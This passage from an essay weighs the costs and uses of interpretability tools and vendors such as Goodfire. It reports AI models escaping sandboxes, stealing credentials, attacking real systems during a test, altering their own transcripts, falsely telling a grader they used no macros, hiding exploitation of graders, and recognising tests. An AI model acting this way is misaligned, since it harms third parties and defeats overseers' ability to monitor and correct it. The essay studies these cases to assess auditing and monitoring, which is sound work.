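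Google still finished Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and five coauthors, all of whom had contributed to the 2025 negative results, wrote that outsiders' research using the first set of dictionaries had encouraged them to build the second. Google evidently thought dictionaries were worth paying for as a public research tool, even though its own team no longer considered them the best use of its time.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable parts and fully explain how those parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning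 that models don't write down. So Anthropic is still interested in reading activations, but it has become less willing to work out a complete account of a model before using any of it.

### Faults without labelled examples

Marks objected that Google's probe experiment was weak evidence about dictionaries. Even with a perfect dictionary, Marks argued, a detector built on a few features might not work much better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted reasoning. Suppose a lab wants a model to give the answer the model believes is correct, but the model might have learned to give the answer that a human grader believes is correct. The lab can't separate these behaviors using the grader's labels, because both produce the same answer when the grader is right, and the labels are wrong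 when the grader is wrong.

Marks and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this problem with a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender and profession always coincided, so the classifier relied partly on gender. With a dictionary, a person could read the descriptions of the features behind its predictions and switch off those related to gender. This required no examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession.

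Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than expected but said the argument still applied to harder cases. Another participant in the exchange doubted that such cases would arise if a lab spent as much on collecting data as it would on interpretability. A $5 million dictionary costs as much as about 80 sets of training examples at $60,000 each, so this is a strong objection for most faults. It is weaker for deception, where extra money may not help if labellers can't recognise a deceptive answer.

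Persona vectors are a more encouraging example of control through activations, and they don't need a dictionary. In 2025 Anthropic researchers built a system that starts with the name and a short description of a character trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait and questions likely to reveal it. The system then takes the average difference in activations, as Kelkar and colleagues did for flattery, but automation removes most of the work of preparing examples.

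The researchers used the vectors to detect changes in a model's character, steer it, and predict which training data would cause unwanted changes. They also added the vector for a bad trait while fine-tuning the model and removed it afterwards. The vector already supplied the trait, so fine-tuning didn't need to change the weights as much to produce it. This method preserved the model's general abilities better than steering against the trait after training.

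The researchers tested this on small open models, and trials on larger ones would be useful. If it works there, a lab could use steering to make ordinary fine-tuning safer. That would lower the cost of fine-tuning, which dictionaries have to compete with.

Steering vectors can still behave unpredictably. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also found two vectors that each worked for one task but together steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained these vectors to show that such effects are possible, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary vectors interfere with each other. But a lab that combines several steering fixes would have to test them together, just as it tests a model after several rounds of fine-tuning.

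Alibaba has also built feature dictionaries for its Qwen models. Qwen-Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders, is intended for steering and other development work as well as research. Its release suggests that a second large developer considered the fixed cost of building dictionaries acceptable. It doesn't show whether Alibaba's engineers have stopped using fine-tuning for any kind of fault.

Users of open models can often avoid the cost of training autoencoders by using published dictionaries, as Bohacek and colleagues did. Neuronpedia, an online library, lists dictionaries for several Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A company that builds on one of these models still has to find and test the features it needs.

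### Reading neurons directly

Researchers began building feature dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who helped discover some of the original examples and now works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs.

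On this view, many responses that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

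Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether individual neurons are interpretable in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

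That is an easy test, because for a *Titanic* neuron it only requires telling passages about the ship apart from passages about tax or cookery, not about other shipwrecks. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron would respond to each token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. This result covers only strong activations. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe models are easy to understand.

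Separate work in Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of the claim. An MLP neuron adds its activation, a, multiplied by a fixed vector, w, to the token's list of numbers:

h′ = h + aw

A neuron's output has the same form as steering, except that the model itself sets the strength. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to a question about the Gospels; the connection is the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

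In their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they added to the output. The method needed no extra training or labelled examples.

| Task | Result with neurons |
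|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than searching by keyword or similarity, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering a model's behaviour | About as good as trained methods |

The detection result suggests that labs should keep using probes when they have labelled data. Neurons would be more useful for new problems that nobody has collected examples of yet, where Marks thought interpretability had the most to offer. The steering result weakens the case for dictionaries more directly, because it removes a reason to train one. But neurons belong only to the MLP part of each layer, so they don't explain how attention moves information between tokens. Changing what a model says about a single fact also usually requires changing many neurons.

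Labeling neurons instead of dictionary features could save a lab a lot of money. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, while a set of 65,536-feature dictionaries for all 32 layers has about 2.1 million features. If an AI agent's descriptions cost ten cents each, labeling the neurons would cost about $46,000 and labeling the features about $210,000. The lab would also save the cost of training 17 billion autoencoder weights. Ten cents may be too low for agents that run several experiments on each neuron, but a higher price would increase the difference.

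According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire. Nobody has yet shown that either neurons or feature dictionaries can replace a lab's routine fine-tuning fixes.

### Moving a dictionary to another model

A lab could also reduce its costs by reusing a dictionary. This seems to work well between a base model and the chat model trained from it. McDougall and colleagues made their chat-model autoencoders by taking the base model's autoencoders and training them further on the chat model's own replies. This was faster than training from scratch, and in earlier Google experiments, most features didn't need replacing. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so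 a lab may be able to keep many of its neuron descriptions too.

Reusing a feature dictionary is much harder when the next model is trained from scratch. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside other researchers' finding that the sets of features are similar overall, even in different language models. A lab could therefore train an equally good dictionary for its next model and still have to describe most of the features again. It would also have to retest any fix that depended on a particular feature.

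Labs could replace feature dictionaries more easily if training them cost less. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations. Those trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally rebuilt activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and even 5 million gave fairly good results. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million, closely matched features learned from 500 million. The number of training steps stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that a lab could use less activation data but doesn't show that it would need proportionally less computing.

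Suppose a lab spends $5 million on dictionaries for one model: $2 million on computing to train autoencoders, $1 million on labels and $2 million on engineers' time, most of it for software. If only the engineers' work carries over to a successor, the carry-over share is 0.4, and each new set of dictionaries costs $3 million, which the lab needs 60 fixes to recover. Labelling neurons instead would save the $2 million on computing, but the agents would have to describe new neurons for each newly trained successor.

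## Reading model internals in safety audits

Anthropic uses feature dictionaries and more elaborate tools to examine a model's activations and find out why it acted as it did. It does this before releasing a model and after a model misbehaves. It publishes some of the results in system cards, the long reports that AI labs issue about a new model's abilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was Anthropic's first to include results from mechanistic interpretability tools.

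### From a perfect score to a suppression test

Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented situations that tempted it to do something harmful, and it did nothing harmful in any of them. But in more than 80 per cent of them it said it suspected a test, according to the model's system card, as cited in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently with real users, so the perfect score was hard to interpret.

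The researchers then looked for an internal sign of this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that the test-related features in their feature dictionary became active more often during post-training, the stage in which a lab turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, published by Transformer, reports that these features also responded to a series of emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. The researchers found other candidate signs without a dictionary, by taking the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for "The following is a real scenario".

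A feature can be active during a test without affecting what the model does. To check, the researchers steered the model away from each candidate direction and ran the tests again. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it also took harmful actions more often, up to 8 or 9 per cent of the time, though the rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the changes.

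The difference is unlikely to be luck. If the true rate of harmful actions had been 8 per cent all along, the chance of seeing none in 100 tries would have been 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But 8 to 9 per cent was the worst result from several settings, so it overstates the typical effect. Even in that setting, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which took harmful actions about 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and didn't conclude that the model was scheming.

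Nanda cited this audit in favour of simple methods. In Nanda's experience, dictionaries still work well for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, while probes and steering vectors work better once researchers know which concept they want to target. Dictionaries are therefore more useful in an audit, where the cause of a problem is often unknown, than in routine repairs.

### Screening the training of Mythos Preview

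Anthropic also used a dictionary of features to look for problems while training Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. *Section 4b*, from a set of outside notes on the model's system card, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. The system used features for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

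According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the notes, the dictionary covered only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It was therefore much cheaper than the full sets of dictionaries discussed earlier. On the same assumptions, computing for one layer of a model that cost $500 million to train would cost about $50,000 with 131,072 features, or $800,000 with a million.

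Early versions of Mythos Preview escaped from sandboxes (closed environments for running programs), stole login details and covered up rule-breaking. *Overview*, from the same notes, reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. This alone doesn't establish intent, because a concealment feature might respond to any text about hiding something, including a transcript of a model doing so. Anthropic therefore used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output, to identify the features that influenced what the model did.

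### Turning activations into text

A dictionary gives an auditor a list of active features, but someone still has to work out what they mean together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English.

It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation, z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to produce the original list of numbers. The two copies train together to minimise the squared error

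L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the words, the words must contain much of the same information.

In the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of short pieces of text, phrased as guesses about what a language model would be attending to. The researchers then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes explanations for new activations, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that lead to the smallest reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from those explanations. Some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

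The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

For example, an error of 0.15 and a distance of 0.5 give a score of 0.7. The first stage typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward explanations for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that only they understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

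False statements are a more serious problem. One explanation of a rhyming couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text, and such errors didn't become rarer with training. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* adds that even an implausible explanation can't be ruled out, because the model's computation might involve what it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on general themes, especially those that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirm their findings with other methods.

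### The cost of reading activations in English

For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, that is

16 × 36 × $2.50 = $1,440

The figure leaves out the first stage, failed runs and staff. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would be about $53,000 for a model with a trillion weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training could be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, but a large lab could afford even ten times this estimate.

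A lab may also be able to start training these tools before the model is finished. Anthropic usually trains them on an early post-training version, and they seem to work on other versions of the same model, although the researchers didn't study this carefully.

The tool costs far more to run than a probe because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost $125, and explaining a sample of 50 tokens would cost about 63 cents. An auditor can afford this for a few suspicious transcripts, but a company couldn't afford to run the tool on every conversation, the way Anthropic runs its probes.

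### Three findings about Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and it still did when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Explanations of its activations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers saw the same pattern in transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

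The researchers suspected that in some training examples, somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The natural remedy is to correct the data and train again. The interpretability tool helped diagnose the fault, but fine-tuning would still be needed to repair it.

In the second problem, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers didn't think it had planned to deceive anyone. The researchers checked this account with dictionary features and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer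 more than one for numbers ending in 92. Here a dictionary was useful for checking an idea that came from another tool.

The third finding was that Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, and in 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

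These percentages are rough. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. If the grading model were wrong about just one explanation in 1,000, this rule would still flag about 5 per cent of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss awareness, and in the blackmail test it detected less than the model had openly expressed. The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. When the researchers rewrote the questions in 11 tests to look more like real requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test.

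### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also has a benchmark with a known answer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because graders supposedly liked it. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind this behaviour.

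The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data. Without natural language autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text contained a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting graders, and didn't reliably help.

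The auditor still failed most of the time, which makes it a weak safeguard. The result also depended on the choice of layer, as autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive. When the agent's search was limited to the pretraining data, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the new tool gave no further benefit. A lab that has all its own training data may therefore do better with a good search, if it knows which part of the data to look in.

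### When models stop writing down their reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs monitor this text because reading it takes little work and often reveals what a model is about to do. The text becomes less useful as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down. Lindsey gave this as one reason the Anthropic interpretability team turned to near-term safety work. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI had reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

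A lab has more reason to pay for a tool that reads activations when its model writes down less of its reasoning. Suppose a text monitor catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour that a model reasons about in writing and 20 per cent of the rest. If the model writes down its reasoning in nine cases out of ten, the monitor misses 17 per cent of misbehaviour overall. If it does so in only five cases out of ten, the monitor misses 45 per cent. An activation-reading tool that catches 30 per cent of what the monitor misses would raise the overall detection rate by about 5 percentage points in the first scenario and 13.5 in the second.

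Written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos Preview once used a macro (an automated shortcut) in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. It wrote nothing about why. Explanations of its activations described the line as a way to fool whoever graded the task.

### Investigations after an incident

Lindsey's other main reason was the growing need to investigate misbehaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

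AISI's researchers tried to find out why by recreating the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who believed its written reasoning could mistake its behaviour for an honest misunderstanding.

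Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this came from better training or from recognising the test. One way to investigate such questions is to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

Much of the work after an incident still involves reading text. When Anthropic searched for other cases of models breaking into outside systems, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no case of similar severity beyond the four Anthropic already knew about. A tool that writes 500 tokens about each activation would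 be impractical for a search that large.

OpenAI's largest incident of the year also supports starting with cheap methods. In July, its agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, used about 1,300 transcripts to investigate. Henry found that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions interpretability. OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor of the agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it hadn't been running.

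The transcripts weren't entirely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter them, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated. Activations could have provided separate evidence, but METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A lab that wants to examine a model's internals after an incident has to keep the model available.

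### Why an audit can justify the cost

The break-even number of fixes doesn't matter much for an audit, because a lab may use a dictionary to investigate only a few faults in each model and often still pays for the fine-tuning that corrects them. The dictionary is worth its cost only if it prevents losses (pL in the earlier formula) or makes the fine-tuning more effective.

Equipping a new model with dictionaries would cost about $3 million on the earlier assumptions. That is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a loss like Intel's $475 million one by about 0.6 percentage points. A single-layer dictionary or a natural language autoencoder would be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction.

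Better diagnosis can also save money on repairs. If engineers would otherwise have to try three sets of training examples, at $60,000 each, to find one that works, a tool that leads them to the right set first saves $120,000. Interpretability used this way complements fine-tuning, so it would still be useful if fine-tuning became cheaper.

### The effect on release decisions

An audit can prevent a loss only if the lab acts on what it finds, and there is little public evidence that findings about internals have stopped a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, rather than because of findings about its internals. The suppression test on Sonnet 4.5 didn't stop that model's release. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but judged that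 this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

Evaluation awareness has more clearly changed how Anthropic treats its own tests. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's responses often identified them as tests and the company no longer trusted the results. Anthropic based that decision mainly on the model's written responses, so it didn't need an expensive tool.

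A clean audit gives a lab little reason to feel safe. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". The auditing benchmark gives a sense of how little. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit finds such a motive 13 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

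(0.10 × 0.87) / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 8.8%

A drop from 10 to 8.8 per cent in the chance of a hidden motive would not change a lab's decision about whether to release the model. If the audit could find 90 per cent of hidden motives, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.1 per cent, which could change the decision.

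## Goodfire and the market for interpretability tools

A lab that won't build its own interpretability tools might still rent them. Coverity spread the cost of its analyser over about 700 customers, and Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, has been trying to do something similar with interpretability since 2024. Goodfire first sold a substitute for fine-tuning and now mostly sells help with training.

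### Steering for rent

Goodfire's first public tool was a desktop interface for Llama 3 8B, which the company described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire had trained an autoencoder on the model, and users could turn the autoencoder's features up or down. In December 2024, *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) announced a product that let developers do this from their own programs.

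A month earlier, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had argued that steering "often makes fine-tuning unnecessary". He said changing a feature needed no training data and was as easy as trying a new prompt. A business with ten groups of customers could adjust how concise or technical replies were for each group without maintaining ten prompts. A customer-service agent could offer bigger discounts when the model detected anger. Ho recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge, which steering can't do.

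Ember's customers paid none of the fixed cost directly, because Goodfire had already trained the autoencoders. But a prompt has no fixed cost either, and Ho's customers were already choosing prompts over fine-tuning. Ember therefore had to outperform a carefully written prompt, which is much harder than undercutting a $60,000 fine-tuning job. On AxBench, steering with dictionary features scored well below prompting.

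In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its autoencoder interface and API. The notice gave no reason.

Goodfire's other statements suggest why it deprecated Ember. In the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from 2025, Ho was already less concerned with adjusting finished models than with tracing faults to their training data and controlling what models learn. Ho's main example was the flattering version of GPT-4o. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, published the same month as the deprecation notice, announced that the company was starting to put more effort into training. By its own account, Goodfire had used interpretability during reinforcement learning to halve a language model's hallucinations, or invented facts. So it had probably concluded that its tools were more useful during training than afterwards. Weak demand for Ember may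 also have contributed, though the company hasn't said so.

### An agent that does the experiments

Goodfire's next product, Silico, began as an internal tool. The customer connects a model, and an AI agent plans and runs experiments on it. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers to find misleading correlations, signs of undertraining and the causes of particular failures. It invites companies that train or fine-tune models to get in touch, so it is now selling to companies that use fine-tuning, the method Ember was supposed to make unnecessary.

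In *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, Ho explained the timing by saying that agents had become good enough to do much of the interpretability work that people used to do. Before that, Ho said, customers couldn't have used such a platform by themselves. Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought Silico looked useful but objected to Goodfire's talk of engineering, saying, "In reality, they are adding precision to the alchemy."

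The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives Silico's price as $1,000 a month per business user. Custom projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures. At the $50,000 saving per fix assumed earlier, a $1 million project pays for itself after 20 fixes. Five Silico users cost $60,000 a year, which two fixes would more than cover. The Silico figure understates the full cost because it leaves out extra usage charges and the customer's staff time. Still, the comparison shows that replacing a team of specialists with an agent lowers the upfront cost.

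### Finding personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted a detector that would help keep its customers' personal data from reaching the outside suppliers of its AI models. According to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, the detector had to work in English and Japanese and pick out individual tokens. Rakuten also ruled out training it on real customers' data.

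Goodfire trained probes on synthetic examples to detect personal data. The probes read features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations of a "sidecar", a separate model that processes the same text. They scored 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when the sidecar model was only prompted to find personal data. Similarly accurate language-model judges cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. Rakuten put the probes into production, which Goodfire calls the first known business use of autoencoders to screen a language model's inputs or outputs.

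All of these figures come from the vendor, whose customer story reports a saving of 15 to 500 times. The exact factor makes little difference to the amount of money saved. If a judge costs a tenth of a cent per check, a million daily checks cost $1,000 a day. A detector that is ten times cheaper saves $900 of that, and one that is 500 times cheaper saves $998. A $1 million custom project would take about three years to pay for itself at this volume, but less than four months at ten million checks a day.

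The saving is plausible, since Anthropic and Google have also found that probes can do much of a language-model judge's work at very low cost. It is less clear that Rakuten needed a feature dictionary. Goodfire found that probes on features handled the change from synthetic to real data better than other methods, but plain probes did better in Google DeepMind's earlier test on unfamiliar prompts. The podcast notes themselves list personal data among the tasks where features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

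### Tracing a fault to its training examples

The clearest outside account of Goodfire's newer work comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its Olmo language models along with the data and recipes used to train them. A late stage of Olmo's training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. There are hundreds of thousands of pairs, so nobody can easily tell what a model will learn from the whole set.

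This stage made Olmo 3 generally more capable but also more willing to answer harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data meant to make the model less willing to answer such requests while keeping the improvements.

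Goodfire's method also predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours the data will strengthen. For example, it correctly predicted that training would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. No developer would have thought to test for this, and a lab could miss a more dangerous change for the same reason.

Interpretability made fine-tuning more effective here, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. A lab that buys this service is therefore paying for fewer failed attempts and fewer surprises after release.

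Ai2 stresses that Goodfire needed much more than the finished model. Goodfire also used the individual response pairs, intermediate versions of the model, the training recipe and the tests. Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen said the team could change one part of the process and measure the effect instead of guessing. The leading commercial labs keep most of this material secret, so Goodfire would have to work inside a lab to do the same for it.

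### OpenAI considers buying the company

Goodfire raised $59 million from investors that included Anthropic, then another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer about a possible acquisition or partnership. At the time, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

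The price was four times Goodfire's valuation in February, and enough to buy 1,000 sets of feature dictionaries at $5 million each. No plausible saving on routine fixes could justify that price. OpenAI would mainly have been paying for people and methods, which were scarce. In 2025 Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. Facebook had made a similar choice in 2013, when it bought the company behind the Infer analyser instead of remaining one of its many customers.

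The timing resembles Intel's after the Pentium recall. After a serious incident made the large-loss term in the break-even formula look bigger, OpenAI became interested in owning Goodfire, which it could have hired at any time. But talks are weaker evidence than a purchase. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it believed it could be more valuable in other ways. The refusal also kept Goodfire available to other labs, since Anthropic or Google would have been unlikely to give an OpenAI subsidiary access to their models.

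The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had been looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. In September, Goodfire published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which describes an internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating. It also describes probes that need little enough compute to look for the signal while a model runs.

### Researchers inside OpenAI

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can use intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

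Goodfire's role differs from the others'. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, its researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

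The other agreements are closer to audits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo will publish two reports and has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, with conclusions for both the company and the public.

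Safety researchers complained that the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

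These limits matter less for Goodfire's work than for an auditor's. An engineer can find the cause of a bad training run without reading office messages, but needs the model, the data and somebody who knows how the run was set up. The agreement also lets Goodfire examine a model while OpenAI is still training it. After the Hugging Face incident, METR couldn't query the main model at all.

Goodfire would be a poor choice as the public's only check on OpenAI. Goodfire may want more work from OpenAI, recently discussed being bought by it, and has OpenAI's main rival as an investor. OpenAI's rules for the programme do include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The agreement is still significant evidence of demand, because a leading lab with its own interpretability researchers has decided that it also wants a supplier's researchers.

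### How much of the cost customers can share

A supplier can spread only the costs that don't depend on a particular customer's model. Let S be what it spends once, on software and methods, R what it spends fitting the tools to each model, and M the number of customers. If every customer has its own model and the supplier charges only enough to cover its costs, each pays

S/M + R

On the earlier estimate for a frontier model, S is about $2 million and R about $3 million. If all the customers use the same open model, they can share R as well, and each pays (S + R)/M.

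| Customers | Cost to each, with separate models | Cost to each, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 10 | $3.2 million | $500,000 |
| 100 | $3.02 million | $50,000 |

If each customer has a separate model, even 100 customers lower the break-even number only from 100 fixes per customer to about 60, whereas one fix each is enough if they all share a model. Coverity was closer to the shared-model case. It had to adapt its analyser to many compilers, but its checks for common bugs worked in much the same way on different customers' code.

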